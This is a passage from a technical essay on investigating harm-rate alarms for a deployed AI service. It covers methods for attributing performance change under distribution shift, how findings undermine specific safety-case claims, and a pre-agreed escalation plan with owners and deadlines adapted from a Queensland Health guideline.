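Replay isn't always possible, because a supplier may have withdrawn the old model, or an auditor may have only the logs. The split into mix and rate effects described earlier works with logs, but it needs a reference rate for every kind of request.

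Two papers from 2023 extended this idea to machine learning. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, by Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, compares performance on the kinds of input that occur in both periods. It divides a decline into parts from more frequent hard inputs, from a changed relation between inputs and outcomes, and from inputs that were rare or absent before. *"Why did the Model Fail?"*, by Zhang, Singh and colleagues, starts from a diagram of the process that generates the data and divides the change in performance among the parts of that process that shifted.

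Both papers consider a fixed model in a changing world. On a harm chart, a change in the relation between requests and harm could mean either that the system behaves differently or that requests with the same labels have become riskier. If the labels miss the relevant difference, the methods can't distinguish these two explanations from logs alone.

Separating the new kinds of input is still useful. Suppose 50 of the 84 excess harms come from a type of request that didn't exist in the reference period. The expected count for those requests is an extrapolation, so those 50 harms are not evidence that the system became worse. The developer should report them separately until it has a baseline for them.

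Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, address a situation closer to a model release. A developer replaces a model with one trained on newer data and wants to know how much performance could change on the old data. They show that the change can't exceed the sum of four terms:

1. the gap between the old model's error on its training sample and its true error
2. the same gap for the new model
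3. the difference between the two models' errors on their own training samples, which they divide further into effects of the data and of the model
4. a penalty for how far the inputs have moved, which is larger for a model that is more sensitive to its inputs

A large term suggests where to look. But the terms add up to an upper limit on the change, so they don't show how much of an actual change each cause produced or whether the new model is better or worse. The method also assumes that the correct answer for a given input stays the same.

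The limit is too loose to use for rare harms. If each harm counts as 1 and each of the two samples has 10 million labelled requests, one of the method's allowances for chance is alone about 94 harms per 100,000 at 95 percent confidence, or about 20 times the crude rate of 4.74 in the running example. Anjidani and colleagues also offer a simpler score for deciding whether to deploy a model. The score closely tracked real changes in performance in their tests on synthetic data and images, but they did not design it to explain an alarm about rare harmful text.

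### Which safety claim has failed

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough in its setting. It usually depends on claims about the system, its users, its safeguards and its monitoring. Each finding from an investigation contradicts a different one of these claims.

| Finding | Claim it contradicts | What the developer has to reconsider |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in the logs or classifier | Monitoring would detect a rise in harm | Earlier results from the same instruments |
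| Riskier requests, same system behavior | Traffic will resemble the reference period | Expected harm in this setting, and the safeguards |
| A filter failed or a prompt changed | The safeguards in use are the ones the developer tested | How it approves and checks changes |
| New version worse on the same requests | The new version is at least as safe as the old one | The release, and the tests that approved it |

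The second row is the easiest to overlook. When replay rules out the model as the cause, a developer may close the investigation and raise the reference rate for other languages from 6 to 9 per 100,000. This returns the ratio to 1.00, but the safety case only includes an argument that 6 is acceptable. The extra harms could also break any promise the developer made about the weekly total. The developer then has to reduce the harm or argue openly that the higher level is acceptable.

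A measurement fault can weaken the safety argument more than its size suggests, because a fault that raised this alarm could also have hidden an earlier problem. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes systems that fail while their measurements look normal. One example is the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system. Auditors treated its false figures as the truth, which led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 sub-postmasters. Bajaj classified 53 percent of 36 public incidents as silent failures of this kind, but Bajaj selected the incidents, so the percentage doesn't show how common such failures are.

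### What to settle before an alarm

If nobody has agreed beforehand how to respond to an alarm, people who want to keep a new version online will find it easier to explain the alarm away. Overreaction is also possible, and Lilford and colleagues warn that managers who read too much into outcome figures can impose capricious sanctions.

Much of the response to an alarm can be settled in advance, as it is in Queensland. Queensland Health's *Variable life adjusted display and other national patient safety indicators guideline* (2024) sets three levels of alarm for each measure. For deaths from stroke, these are 30, 50 and 75 percent above the state average. The hospital must respond only to an alarm at the highest level, and has 30 calendar days to submit its response. The review must involve at least a clinician and a coding specialist, a named officer approves it, and a committee judges whether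 the plan is adequate. If the hospital doesn't respond, the matter eventually goes to the head of the health department.

Thirty days is too long for a large AI service, because 84 excess harms a week would add up to another 360 in that time. The table gives a faster plan, with illustrative deadlines, for a service with 10 million requests a week.

| Trigger | Owner | Deadline | Restriction until then |
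|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm on the adjusted chart | Head of monitoring | Check the logs and classifier within 1 day | Stop extending the new version to more users |
| Excess remains after those checks | Head of safety testing | Replay both versions within 3 days | Send the affected kinds of request to the old version |
| Old version is no safer | Person who approved the safety case | Revise the case within 1 week | Apply a stricter filter to those requests |
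| Any missed deadline | Chief executive | Decide within 1 day | Keep the restriction in place |

The restrictions are precautions and don't imply that anyone has found a problem with the model. Keeping them in place after a missed deadline removes the incentive to delay. A stricter filter will refuse some legitimate requests, so the plan should specify how many such refusals the developer will accept and who can lift the filter.

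One of Queensland's rules would be risky for AI developers to copy. If a hospital's structure or resources fully explain an alarm, the committee can excuse the hospital from reviewing further alarms on that measure for 12 months. This avoids repeating an investigation with a known answer, but a new problem could develop unnoticed. An AI developer with a known cause it can't yet fix should estimate how much harm that cause adds and investigate again if harm rises by more than that amount.
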